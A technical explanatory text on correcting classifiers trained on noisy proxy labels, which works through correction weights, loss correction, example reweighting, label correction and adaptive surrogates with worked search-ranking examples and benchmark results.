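### Two classes and one basis function

The search example shows what the weights do. It has two classes, accuracy as the metric, and one basis function that covers every case. One probe always predicts "good", and the other always predicts "not good".

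The first probe agrees with the proxy label on every clicked result and on no other, so its proxy statistics are π̃ for clicks and 0 for non-clicks. Its accuracy on the clean set is π, the share of results that are truly good. The first equation is therefore α₁π̃ = π. The second probe gives α₀(1 − π̃) = 1 − π in the same way, so

α₁ = π/π̃ and α₀ = (1 − π)/(1 − π̃).

Each class's weight is its clean prevalence divided by its proxy prevalence. The corrected rule shows a result when α₁η̃ > α₀(1 − η̃), or equivalently when η̃ > α₀/(α₁ + α₀).

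With the earlier click rates, ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0.1, the right threshold for accuracy is 0.35 whatever the prevalence. The weights give the following thresholds instead:

| Share of results that are good (π) | Click rate (π̃) | Weight for "good" | Weight for "not good" | Threshold on η̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 1.33 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
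| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.43 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 1.56 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

The threshold is right when half the results are good. When 20% are good, the click rate is also 20%, both weights equal 1, and the correction does nothing. When 10% are good, the correction moves the threshold the wrong way, to 0.61, and the engine hides more good results than before.

This happens because a multiplier can only scale a probability. Under these click rates, the true relation is η = 2η̃ − 0.2, where the −0.2 arises because users click on some bad results. The weighted score α₁η̃ has no such constant term, so it equals η only at the average case, where η̃ = π̃ and η = π, and the approximation gets worse further from that point. If 20% of results are good, the average case has η̃ = 0.2, well below 0.35, where the most accurate classifier switches its decision.

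The best threshold for balanced error is exactly at the average case, so the weights always give the correct threshold for that metric. Its coefficients are proportional to 1/π and 1/(1 − π), so the weights are proportional to 1/π̃ and 1/(1 − π̃), and the threshold is π̃. The fourth row is correct because accuracy and balanced error favour the same decisions when π = 0.5. But this is of little practical use, since that threshold can be found without true labels.

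The method also does better when the proxy has few false positives. In the position model, users never click on an irrelevant result, so η̃ = 0.9η in slot 1 and η̃ = 0.3η in slot 8. Both lines pass through zero, and the weight for "good" is exactly right. If 20% of the results in each slot are good, calculating separately for each slot gives thresholds of 0.47 and 0.20. The right thresholds are 0.45 and 0.15, so the method makes most of the correction, including the large difference between the slots.

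Other probes would give a different answer. For example, suppose the base classifier is the model from the earlier confusion matrix, which has an accuracy of 0.8 on ratings, and ε is 0.1. With 20% of results good, the equations then give a threshold of about 0.45 instead of 0.5. If weights of the assumed form could reproduce the metric exactly, every set of well-separated probes would give the same weights, apart from sampling error. A developer could therefore compare the answers from several sets and treat a large disagreement as a sign that the basis functions do not fit the mismatch.

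In this small case, the threshold search from the previous section is better because it finds 0.35 directly. The calculation is more useful when there are several groups or classes, or when the metric depends on them jointly.

### What the off-diagonal weights add

The method so far uses only the diagonal of the confusion matrix: a classifier earns points when its prediction agrees with the proxy label and nothing when it disagrees. In an appendix, Hiranandani and colleagues give a general version in which predicting j for an example with proxy label i earns W_ij(x) points. The corrected decision is then the class j with the largest

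Σ_i W_ij(x) η̃_i(x).

Each class's score can now draw on the proxy probabilities of all the classes, which is what undoing class-conditional noise requires. For accuracy, the exact weights are the entries of the inverse transition matrix, T⁻¹. In the search example they are:

| Proxy label | Points for predicting "good" | Points for predicting "not good" |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| No click | −0.2 | 1.2 |

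The score for "good" is 1.8η̃ − 0.2(1 − η̃) = 2η̃ − 0.2, which equals η. The score for "not good" is 1 − η, so the two scores are equal at η̃ = 0.35 for every prevalence.

The developer can find these weights without knowing the flip rates, but constant probes are no longer enough. At least one probe has to make predictions that vary across results. The model from the earlier confusion matrix can serve as this probe. It agrees with clicks on 105 clicked and 605 unclicked results out of 1,000, and its accuracy on ratings is 0.8. Adding its equation to the two from the constant probes gives a threshold of exactly 0.35. With 1,000 clean cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points. An error of that size moves the threshold only to 0.34 or 0.36, if the measured prevalence is right.

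Negative weights also solve the problem of the swapped cats and dogs that defeated multipliers in the CIFAR-10 example. The inverse of that part of the transition matrix gives

score for cat = 3η̃_dog − 2η̃_cat,

and the reverse for dogs. A clear photograph of a cat has proxy probabilities of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat, so it scores 1 as a cat and 0 as a dog.

The general version has two practical difficulties. The first is that its equations have no unique solution. A classifier's predictions for the examples with proxy label i always add up to the share of examples with that label, so some columns of Σ are linear combinations of others and the inverse in the appendix does not exist. Least squares still finds a solution, and it does not matter which one, because the solutions differ only by amounts that raise every class's score equally.

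The other difficulty is the number of coefficients, which rises from LK to LK². Ten classes and ten clusters would need 1,000 coefficients, as many as there were images in the clean set for the CIFAR-10 experiment. Hiranandani and colleagues used diagonal weights in all their experiments and relied on clusters for the flexibility that diagonal weights lack. They expect that off-diagonal weights would further improve the CIFAR-10 result.

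The main text of their paper also lists exact weights for several kinds of noise, but these can give the wrong threshold. They come from multiplying the metric's coefficients by the entries of T⁻¹ one by one, which for accuracy sets every off-diagonal weight to zero. In the search example, the remaining weights are 1.8 and 1.2, which give a threshold of 0.4. The ordinary matrix product of T⁻¹ and the coefficients gives the correct threshold of 0.35.

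*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) also corrects probabilities at test time. It derives formulas that remove the effect of label noise from a trained network's outputs, for two classes and for a restricted pattern of errors among several classes. These formulas assume a form of noise, whereas the probes learn the correction from measured scores.

### Metrics that are not simple sums

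How much one more correct prediction raises the G-mean depends on the classifier's current performance. The earlier model correctly accepts 150 good results and correctly rejects 650 others. The G-mean is proportional to the square root of the product of these two numbers, so one more correct acceptance raises it about 4.3 times (650/150) as much as one more correct rejection. For small changes to the classifier, the G-mean therefore behaves like a weighted sum of correct acceptances and correct rejections, with weights in the ratio 4.3 to 1.

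Hiranandani and colleagues use this fact in a loop based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard way to maximise a concave function by solving a series of linear problems. In each round, they measure the current classifier on the clean set, work out the coefficients of the local sum, use the probes to find the correction weights for that sum, and build the corresponding corrected classifier. They then mix the new classifier into the current one. The new classifier's share in round t is 2/(t + 1), so it replaces the current classifier in the first round, then makes up two-thirds of the mixture in the second and half in the third.

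In the search example with 20% of results good, the two constant probes and the 4.3-to-1 coefficients give a threshold of 0.188 on the click probability, compared with an ideal threshold of 0.194 for the same coefficients. Diagonal weights do almost no harm here because the decision falls close to the average case, where they are accurate. The G-mean rewards balance between the classes, so it probably favors the method more than accuracy does when positives are rare.

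The loop ends with a randomised classifier, which picks one of the corrected classifiers at random for each case. It can therefore give different answers to identical cases, which might be unacceptable in an engine. Hiranandani and colleagues point to existing techniques for replacing it with a fixed classifier that performs about as well.

The developer does not need a formula for the metric. If someone else computes the metric and returns only a score, the developer can use probes very close to the current classifier, with a small ε, and estimate the local coefficients from the differences in their scores. These estimates are noisy, because a probe that changes few predictions changes the score only a little, and on a small clean set chance can easily hide such a difference.

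### The error bound

Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the method works if the basis functions can capture the mismatch. Specifically, they assume that for every metric of the simple kind with coefficients of limited size, some weights of the form above reproduce the true metric to within ν for every classifier. They also assume that the absolute values of the coefficients α sum to at most some number B.

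Under this assumption, the distance between the estimated coefficients and the ideal ones is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

(LK/γ²) · [√(L log(LK|H|/δ)/n_proxy) + √(L log(LK/δ)/(c² n_clean))] + ν√(LK)/γ.

Here n_proxy and n_clean are the sizes of the two samples, |H| is the number of classifiers the probes come from, and c is the lowest score among the probes. The number γ measures how well the probes separate the coefficients. Each probe must have a value of at least γ on its own statistic and much smaller values on the others.

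In the formula, |H| appears only alongside n_proxy. The developer chooses the probes using only the proxy data, so choosing from a large set of probes does not increase the risk of overfitting the clean set. The sampling error from the clean set falls in proportion to 1/√n_clean.

The bound grows quickly with the number of clusters. A probe's statistic for a cluster and class cannot exceed the share of all proxy examples that are in that cluster and have that label. For ten slots and an overall click rate of 20%, the clicks in an average slot make up 2% of all examples, so γ is at most 0.02 and 1/γ² is at least 2,500. The bound therefore shows which quantities matter but is far too loose to predict the error with a clean set of a few hundred cases. A separate bound for the simple probes used in the experiments has the same weakness, because a rare class in a small cluster makes the equations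 hard to solve accurately.

A second theorem covers the whole loop when the metric is known, smooth and concave. It bounds the gap between the final classifier and the best possible one by a sum of terms for the error in the model's proxy probabilities, the error in the weights, the sampling error in the clean set, the limited number of rounds, and ν. More data and more rounds can shrink every term except ν, provided the model is flexible enough to learn η̃. If the basis functions do not fit the mismatch, adding more proxy or true labels will not remove the resulting error.

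The theorem covers instance-dependent noise only to the extent that the chosen basis functions can approximate the weights for that noise, and ν measures the approximation error. What seems to be a misprint makes it easy to overstate this coverage. Among their examples of settings where the assumption holds, Hiranandani and colleagues pair a single constant basis function with the abbreviation for instance-dependent noise. By their own definitions, the weights for instance-dependent noise vary with x, which a constant cannot do, so they almost certainly meant instance-independent noise. The same abbreviation appears in Hiranandani's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications*, which includes this work.

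The same example requires T to be diagonal. Since each row of T sums to 1, T must then be the identity matrix, which means no label is ever wrong. For real class-conditional noise, diagonal weights with a constant basis function generally leave a positive ν, as in the search example. An exact correction generally requires the version in the appendix.

### Results on three datasets

Hiranandani and colleagues compared their method with many alternatives, testing each on five random splits of the data. The table gives the average scores, where higher is better.

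| Method | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Adult, G-mean | Adience, F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.760 |
| Model trained only on the clean set | 0.386 | 0.394 | 0.708 |
| The same, trained to maximise the metric | – | 0.652 | 0.760 |
| Threshold or class multipliers | 0.733 | 0.672 | 0.759 |
| Learning to reweight | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.773 |
| Forward correction | 0.757 | 0.214 | – |
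| Importance weighting | – | 0.662 | 0.760 |
| Adaptive surrogates | – | 0.682 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the clean set | 0.769 | 0.631 | 0.781 |
| Correction weights | 0.781 | 0.685 | 0.815 |

Learning to reweight adjusts the example weights while the model trains, and forward correction builds an estimate of T into the training loss. Importance weighting trains on the large sample but gives more weight to the examples that most resemble the clean set. Jiang and colleagues' adaptive surrogates method retrains the model in every round.

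The CIFAR-10 training labels had the artificial noise described earlier, and 1,000 images kept their true labels. The correction weights raised accuracy by 20 percentage points over the uncorrected network and by almost 5 over plain class multipliers.

The extra five points probably come from the clusters. With one basis function and constant probes, each class's weight is its clean prevalence divided by its proxy prevalence. Birds make up 10% of the images but only 4% of the proxy labels, so their weight is 2.5, while planes get 0.625. Such weights are enough to correct the birds, trucks and deer. But cats and dogs swap labels at equal rates, so their prevalences do not change, both weights equal 1, and the weights do not correct the swap. A perfect model of the proxy probabilities would then get eight of the ten classes right, one fewer than with the best multipliers.

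Hiranandani and colleagues used cross-validation to choose between this version and one with ten soft clusters, each centred on the clean images of one true class. The ten clusters did better. With them, an image that looks like the clean cats can get a higher weight for "cat" than an image that looks like the clean dogs. The correction in effect uses the clean set to recognise cats, as well as to measure how often their labels are wrong.

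The lead over fine-tuning is much less certain than the lead over the uncorrected model. It is 1.2 points, only about 1.4 times its standard error. The correction weights' scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across splits, compared with 0.5 for fine-tuning. The paper calls the method significantly better than all the alternatives, but its CIFAR-10 table has none of the significance marks that appear beside the main results on the other datasets.

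The Adult experiment, which uses "husband" as the proxy for "male", is the closest of the three to a real proxy problem. With a clean set of about 350 people, the correction weights raised the G-mean from 0.654 to 0.685, a gain of only 0.031. Moving the threshold alone gained 0.018, and the remaining 0.013 equals one standard deviation of the threshold method's results across splits. The correction weights beat adaptive surrogates by 0.003, which was statistically significant but of little practical importance. They had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about a fifth of the time.

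The choice of basis functions may explain why the gain was so small. Cross-validation could choose from a constant, indicators for private and other employment, and an indicator for income. None of these directly separates married people from unmarried ones, but marriage largely determines whether a man's proxy label is correct, because an unmarried man never counts as a husband. The theorem's ν was therefore probably large. Adding an indicator for unmarried people would not have solved the problem by itself, because they all have negative proxy labels, so the proxy can't distinguish the men from the women.

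Two methods lowered the G-mean, fine-tuning to 0.631 and forward correction to 0.214. Hiranandani and colleagues attribute forward correction's drop to a poor match between its noise model and this kind of noise. Forward correction had come third on CIFAR-10, where the noise was exactly the kind it assumes.

In the Adience experiment, the labels were correct but the population changed. A network learned to recognise gender from photographs of younger people and was tested on older people, with 800 older faces as the clean set. The correction weights reached an F-measure of 0.815 when the method treated the metric as unknown and 0.804 when it used the metric's formula. Both were clearly better than fine-tuning, which reached 0.781. Moving the threshold did not help.

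This is the method's most convincing improvement, but we learn little from it about proxy labels. It also does not directly test the second theorem, because the F-measure is not a concave function of the correct predictions. If only the mix of faces had changed, the exact correction would have multiplied both classes' probabilities at a given x by the same number, so only a single threshold would have needed adjusting. Adjusting the threshold did not help, so the gain probably came from correcting mistakes the network made on older faces. The weights can compensate for model errors as well as label errors because they depend on how classifiers score on the clean set.

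### How small the clean set can be

Hiranandani and colleagues varied the size of the clean set on Adience, this time maximising accuracy. With clean sets of 200 to 2,000 faces, the correction weights generally did better than fine-tuning, and both methods improved as the clean set grew. With 100 faces, 0.8% of the training set's size, the correction weights overfitted and lost their advantage.

That failure is unsurprising, because the method may have to estimate many quantities. In the main Adience experiment, the richest set of basis functions had six soft clusters, one for each combination of gender and age group, so a hundred faces would supply only about 17 per cluster. Cross-validation can choose fewer clusters, but that choice depends on the same small sample. For a clean set of about a hundred cases, a single threshold is probably the safer correction.

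### When the metric is somebody else's score

The method can also be used when the developer can't see the labels that the metric needs. In the fairness experiment described earlier, the hidden score for predictions of income combined the true positive and true negative rates of men and women. Tuning a threshold had raised it from 0.736 to 0.812. Adaptive surrogates also reached 0.812 and the correction weights reached 0.822, so most of the improvement again came from the threshold. The remaining gain depended on the basis functions, since adding indicators for "husband" and "wife", which are closely related to gender, improved the score by about one point over a constant basis function.

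The pattern was similar in three tests with correct labels and the group-averaged F-measure. The correction weights scored 0.652 on reoffending data, compared with 0.629 for adaptive surrogates, 0.670 compared with 0.665 on Adult, and 0.536 compared with 0.533 on credit default data. Jiang and colleagues got 0.631 on the reoffending data and 0.536 on the credit data by moving thresholds. If their runs are comparable with these, the more elaborate correction weights raised the score by about 0.02 on the reoffending data and did not raise it on the credit data.

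In the thesis, Hiranandani considers replacing the score with human judgement. People often find it hard to give a classifier an absolute score but can say which of two they prefer, and companies already collect such preferences when they show two versions of a website to different users. In principle, enough comparisons between classifiers close to the current one would reveal the local coefficients, and the rest of the loop could stay the same. But each round would require solving an optimisation problem to construct a new set of classifiers to compare. Hiranandani also leaves open how to find the coefficients when the clusters overlap.

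## Correcting the loss or the example weights during training

Thresholds and correction weights change how a developer uses a trained model, but not what the model has learned. If two kinds of case get the same outputs because telling them apart did not help to predict the proxy, adjusting those outputs cannot separate them, but retraining with a different objective sometimes can.

The argument is strongest for simple models. Suppose a logistic regression could exactly describe η, the share of users who would rate a result as good. With the earlier click rates, the click probability is 0.1 + 0.5η, which stays between 0.1 and 0.6. No logistic regression has that shape, so one trained on clicks can only approximate it, and the approximation generally tilts the decision boundary as well as shifting it. A new threshold can undo the shift but not the tilt. If the training loss takes the click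 rates into account, the regression can fit η directly.

A perfectly flexible model with unlimited data does not have this problem. It learns η̃ exactly, and under class-conditional noise, thresholding η̃ then gives the same decisions as training with a corrected loss. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) concede that in principle a deep network should not need a corrected loss, but expect one to help when the sample is finite. How much retraining helps therefore depends on how far a real model falls short of this ideal.

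*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, groups the methods by whether they adjust the loss, the example weights or the labels. Methods in another group learn the adjustment rule from data.

### Backward and forward correction

Patrini and colleagues proposed two corrections for class-conditional noise with a known transition matrix T. Backward correction computes the ordinary loss for every possible true label and multiplies this list of losses by T⁻¹. Let q be the model's probability that a result is good, so that the ordinary loss is ℓ_good = −log q if the result is good and ℓ_bad = −log(1 − q) if it is not. In the search example, the corrected losses are

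loss for a click = 1.8 ℓ_good − 0.8 ℓ_bad,

loss for no click = −0.2 ℓ_good + 1.2 ℓ_bad.

Suppose q = 0.8, so that ℓ_good is 0.22 and ℓ_bad is 1.61. The corrected loss is then −0.89 for a click and 1.89 for no click. Users click on 60% of good results, so the corrected loss for a good result averages 0.6 × (−0.89) + 0.4 × 1.89 = 0.22. They click on 10% of bad results, so the corrected loss for a bad result averages 0.1 × (−0.89) + 0.9 × 1.89 = 1.61. Both averages equal the ordinary loss on the true label. This holds for any q, so the corrected loss on clicks is an unbiased estimate of the loss on ratings.

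Forward correction changes the predictions instead. It multiplies the model's class probabilities by Tᵀ to get proxy-label probabilities, then compares these with the proxy label. In the example, the predicted click probability is 0.1 + 0.5q. The average loss is lowest when this equals η̃, which happens when q = η. After training, the developer uses q without applying T. Forward correction guarantees less than backward correction, because only the position of the minimum matches that of the clean loss.

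| Model's probability of "good" (q) | Backward loss, click | Backward loss, no click | Forward loss, click | Forward loss, no click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.72 | −0.05 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | −0.89 | 1.89 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | −3.67 | 5.52 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The backward loss for a click has no lower limit as q approaches 1. A network flexible enough to memorise which results users clicked can therefore keep lowering its training loss without learning anything about ratings. *SIGUA* (2018) links these negative losses to overfitting and proposes a version that cannot go below zero. The backward loss is also noisier. In the example, the difference between the losses for a click and for no click is twice what it would be without the correction, and it grows without limit as the sum of the two flip rates approaches 1. Patrini and colleagues suggest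 mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which limits the noise, but the loss is then no longer exactly unbiased. Forward correction does not invert T, and its loss for a click never falls below −log 0.6, or 0.51.

Forward correction also did better in most of their experiments. One used the CIFAR-10 mislabelling described earlier, in which 60% of birds are labelled as planes, 60% of cats as dogs and 60% of dogs as cats. A 32-layer network reached an accuracy of 53.6% without correction, 74.3% with backward correction and 87.6% with forward correction, compared with about 90% on clean labels. Unlike class multipliers, forward correction can undo the swap between cats and dogs, because T includes the error rate in each direction. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, forward correction raised accuracy from 17.1% to 68.4%, almost exactly the accuracy without noise. These results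 are from single runs. Correction with a perfect T can still fail once a network has memorised its proxy labels.

However, the developer rarely knows T. Patrini and colleagues estimated it from proxy data alone by extending the two-class method described earlier. For each class, they found an image that the model confidently assigned to that class, assumed the label was correct, and used the model's predicted proxy probabilities for that image as a row of T. With this estimate, forward correction scored 77.6% on CIFAR-10 but only 15.9% on CIFAR-100, which is worse than no correction.

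The gain was also small on a real proxy. Clothing1M contains a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, labeled from user tags. Patrini and colleagues estimated T from photographs that had both proxy and true labels, and forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. A good estimate of T can't help much if a single matrix describes the errors poorly. Patrini and colleagues describe class-conditional noise as an approximation, which is most plausible when non-experts confuse two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, regardless of what the particular photograph looks like.

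### Estimating T from the clean set

A clean set removes the need to guess which cases belong to each class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, first train a model on the proxy labels. They run it on the clean cases of true class i, which do not need proxy labels, and average its predicted proxy probabilities to get row i of T. They then train a new model, using forward correction for the proxy examples and the ordinary loss for the clean ones.

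Averaging the first model's probabilities over the clean cases is better than counting which class it predicts for each one, because the counts exaggerate the errors. Suppose the model gives every bird a probability of 0.6 for plane and 0.4 for bird. Averaging gives the correct row, but the model predicts "plane" every time, so counting would put the share of mislabeled birds at 100% instead of 60%.

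The averages are right only if the proxy label does not depend on the true label once the features are known. This holds when the features determine the true class, as they do for most photographs, but usually not for search results. Suppose η is 0.8 for half the results and 0.2 for the other half, so a perfect click model predicts 0.5 and 0.2. Four-fifths of the results that users rate as good come from the first half, so the average predicted click probability for good results is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44, instead of the true rate of 0.6. For the other results, the average is 0.26 instead of 0.1. Forward correction with these averages would push q to 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, making the model certain about results on which a fifth of users disagree. If the clean cases also carry proxy labels, the developer can avoid this bias by counting clicks directly. With 200 good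 results, the standard error of the measured click rate would be about 3.5 percentage points.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on artificial noise, with clean sets that made up 5% to 25% of the training data. The table gives the percentage error averaged over noise levels from 0% to 100%.

| Data | Clean set only | Uncorrected | Forward, T from proxy data | T from clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
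| CIFAR-10 | 29.4 | 42.6 | 23.0 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.3 | 53.7 | 51.9 | 30.2 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 35.6 | 38.3 | 37.9 | 23.3 |
| Parts of speech (Twitter) | 25.3 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 18.4 |

Much smaller clean sets also worked for some kinds of noise. In a test on SVHN, another image dataset, with only 0.1% of the data clean, the method cut the average error from 51.0% to 19.4% when the mislabeled examples in each class all got the same wrong label. When the wrong labels were spread over all classes, it cut the error only from 25.5% to 24.4%. The estimate of T was not the main limitation, since substituting the true T in one CIFAR-100 test improved the result by less than one point.

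In all of these experiments, one matrix described the noise exactly. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested proxy labels from a weak image classifier, whose errors depend on the image, and the gains were smaller. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the error fell from 28.3% to 26.9%, and with 5,000 it fell from 25.9% to 19.2%. The census experiment with "husband" as the proxy is a more extreme case. Forward correction did far worse there than no correction, because a single row of T for all men cannot represent errors that depend on marriage.

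### Learning a weight for each example

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, avoid T by giving every proxy example its own weight. The weights should be those that produce the best model on the clean set, which makes this a two-level problem:

- **Inner level:** for given weights w, find the parameters θ*(w) that minimise the weighted loss Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ) on the proxy examples.
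- **Outer level:** find the weights, none of them negative, for which θ*(w) has the lowest average loss on the clean set.

An exact solution would require training a model to completion for every set of weights tried. Ren and colleagues instead choose new weights at every training step. They take a trial step on a small batch of proxy examples, measure the loss on the clean set, and calculate how that loss would change if each example counted slightly more. With step size α, giving example i a small weight ε moves the parameters by −αε∇ℓ_i, which changes the clean loss by approximately

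−αε (∇ℓ_clean · ∇ℓ_i).

The clean loss therefore falls when the two gradients point in similar directions. The method gives each example a weight proportional to the dot product of the two gradients, or zero if the product is negative, and rescales the weights in the batch to sum to 1. It then discards the trial step and takes a real one with these weights.

In logistic regression, the gradient for an example is the output minus the label, multiplied by the features. If the model currently outputs 0.5 for every example, a clean result with features (1, 1) that a user rated as good has the gradient (−0.5, −0.5). A clicked result with features (1, 0) has the gradient (−0.5, 0), and its dot product with the clean gradient is 0.25. An identical result that nobody clicked has the gradient (0.5, 0) and a dot product of −0.25, so its weight is zero. An example therefore gets a positive weight if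 it resembles the clean examples and its label pushes the model in the same direction as theirs.

The method does not assume any particular form of noise, but it can only choose among existing proxy labels. If 60% of birds are labeled "plane", it can ignore those and learn from the other 40%. In the census data, no unmarried man has a positive proxy label, so reweighting can remove wrong labels for that group but cannot add correct ones.

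Ren and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size and smooth losses, the loss on the clean examples used for weighting never rises during training. The guarantee doesn't extend to new examples, so overfitting is still possible. The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

They also tested randomly drawn weights as a baseline. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped uniformly, ordinary training reached 68.0%, random weights 86.1% and learned weights 86.9%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came without any information from the clean set. The researchers suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, making it harder for the network to fit the noise. Learned weights mattered more when 40% of labels flipped to a single class. They scored 86.7% using ten clean images per class, compared with 69.5% for random weights. With only 15 clean images in total, accuracy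 fell by two points.

In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, the method did worse than their own, which corrects with an estimated T. Its average error on CIFAR-10 was 27.3%, compared with 6.9% for theirs. On CIFAR-100 its error was 70.0%, worse than the 54.4% of uncorrected training. The noise in these tests was exactly the kind their method assumes, which partly explains the size of the gap.

### Replacing the proxy labels

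Setting a mislabeled example's weight to zero removes the wrong label's effect on training, but it also wastes the example. In *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning*, Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais (2019) instead train a second network to replace the label. This network takes an example's features and proxy label and outputs a probability for each class, and the main model uses these probabilities as its training targets. After a few steps, the method adjusts the second network to reduce the main model's loss on examples with true labels. Because the replacement label can depend on the features, the method can in principle handle instance-dependent noise.

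The comparison with an estimated T fits this explanation. On CIFAR-10 with class-conditional noise and 1,000 clean images, label correction averaged 86.8%, and the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, which estimates T, averaged 86.6%. On Clothing1M, where the label errors are real, label correction reached 75.8%, two points more than their method. But label correction also did better on CIFAR-100 and four text datasets, where the noise was class-conditional, so flexibility about the noise cannot be the whole explanation. A later reweighting method did much worse than both on the artificial noise, with 65.1% on CIFAR-10, but matched the estimated T on Clothing1M.

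Training through two networks at once is slow and uses a lot of memory. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* trains them in turn. The main network trains for several epochs (passes through the data). Then a small correction network learns from the clean cases and their simulated proxy labels, and produces new labels for the next round. The correction network takes the main network's internal features as input, which gave better results than using its final outputs. The method mixes the corrections from all rounds so far with the original proxy label, so that one bad correction doesn't spoil the training. It chooses the proportions on a held-out fifth of the clean set.

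The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100 at a noise level of 60%. The methods used 5,000 clean images in every row except the last and the one for uncorrected training.

| Method | Symmetric noise | Errors to similar classes | Instance-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 26.8 | 30.8 | 20.9 |
| Estimated transition matrix | 26.1 | 31.5 | 33.2 |
| Learned weights | 29.6 | 32.0 | 22.8 |
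| Closed-loop correction | 50.7 | 63.2 | 55.0 |
| Closed-loop correction, 1,000 clean images | 43.5 | 53.6 | 46.5 |

Part of this lead arises because the other methods get worse late in training. Under symmetric noise, uncorrected training reached 49.9% at its best epoch, one point below closed-loop correction at its best, and learned weights reached 54.2%, higher than both. The correction matters most under instance-dependent noise, which a single T describes badly. There, the best epochs were 24.1% without correction and 55.1% with it, so stopping early would not close the gap.

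On Clothing1M, the method reached 80.2% accuracy with all 50,000 clean labels and 78.2% with a tenth of them, compared with 69.2% for uncorrected training. An epoch took 0.55 hours on average, while two methods that train through both levels at once took three hours or more. Hendrycks and colleagues had already reported a similar accuracy, 80.7%, in 2018, with a different network and all the clean labels. Their method scored only 73.7% when Zheng and colleagues ran it, so training details can evidently matter more on this dataset than the choice of correction.

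Some recent methods try to work without a clean set. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train two networks and treat an example as clean when both networks' predictions match its recorded label. They then estimate T with a model trained on those examples. Their method removed about a quarter of the label errors on average across six datasets. But a match is weak evidence that a label is correct when the proxy measures something different from the true label. If users reliably click on sensational headlines, both networks will learn to predict those clicks, and the method will treat the clicks as correct labels.

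### Labels biased against a group

Sometimes the developer knows how often the true label should be positive in each group but has no true labels for individual cases. Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, use such knowledge to reweight the training data. They assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness condition, such as equal rates of positives in two groups, and that the biased labels are as close as possible to the true ones given some amount of bias. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

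When the fairness condition is equal rates of positives, this assumption implies that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. If the factor is one third, a person with a clean probability of 0.5, or odds of 1, has biased odds of 1/3 and a proxy probability of 0.25. Giving the group's positive examples three times the weight of its negative ones restores the odds to 1. The method finds the factor by training a classifier, measuring how far its predictions are from the fairness condition, adjusting the weights and training again. The experiments used 100 rounds. The method needs no clean set, but a developer who has one could use it to estimate each group's true rate of positives instead of assuming the rates are equal.

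The assumption covers a labeller who is harsher on one group in doubtful cases, but not one who misses obvious cases, because multiplying the odds never changes a probability of 0 or 1. Class-conditional noise, as in the search example, does change those probabilities.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on handwritten digits after changing the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". Given only that 10% of digits should be 2s, the method reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 88.2% without correction, 89.8% with adjusted thresholds and 97.9% with true labels. This noise violates the method's assumption, since a clear 7 has no chance of being a 2 under the true labels, so the weights seem to work even when the assumption doesn't fully hold. The evidence from standard fairness datasets is weaker. On Adult, the method cut the difference in positive predictions between groups from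 0.117 to 0.004 and raised the error from 14.2% to 16.5%, but the error was measured against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, the error could rise even if the correction worked.

### Adaptive surrogates

The adaptive-surrogates method of Jiang and colleagues uses the clean set to choose a balance between a few training losses. With proxy labels, they used two: the average loss on proxy-positive examples and the average loss on proxy-negative ones. They assume that the true metric M, here the error rate on true labels, is approximately an unknown function ψ of these surrogate losses,

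M(θ) ≈ ψ(ℓ₁(θ), ℓ₂(θ)),

and that lowering either loss never makes the metric worse.

In each round, the method first makes small random changes to the model's parameters (1,000 in the experiments). For each one, it records how the two losses change on the proxy data and how the metric changes on the clean set. A linear regression on these records estimates how much the metric depends on each loss. The method uses this estimate to set new targets for the two losses, then trains the model until its losses are as close as possible to the targets or below them. Each round uses the clean set to estimate only two slopes, however many parameters the model has.

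The method doesn't use a transition matrix, so the noise need not be class-conditional. It depends on how well the two losses on proxy labels can predict the true metric, and the researchers' convergence guarantee gets weaker as that prediction gets worse. The method is also the most direct test of the argument for retraining, because changing the balance between the losses can rotate a linear boundary, which changing a threshold cannot do.

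The table compares the method's test errors with the earlier threshold results for the same two proxies, "wife" on Adult and a shared phone number on business matching. The hinge and sigmoid losses both approximate the number of errors, and the sigmoid is the closer approximation.

| Data | Uncorrected | New threshold | Adaptive surrogates, hinge | Adaptive surrogates, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
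| Adult | 0.333 | 0.322 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| Business matching | 0.340 | 0.251 | 0.256 | 0.236 |

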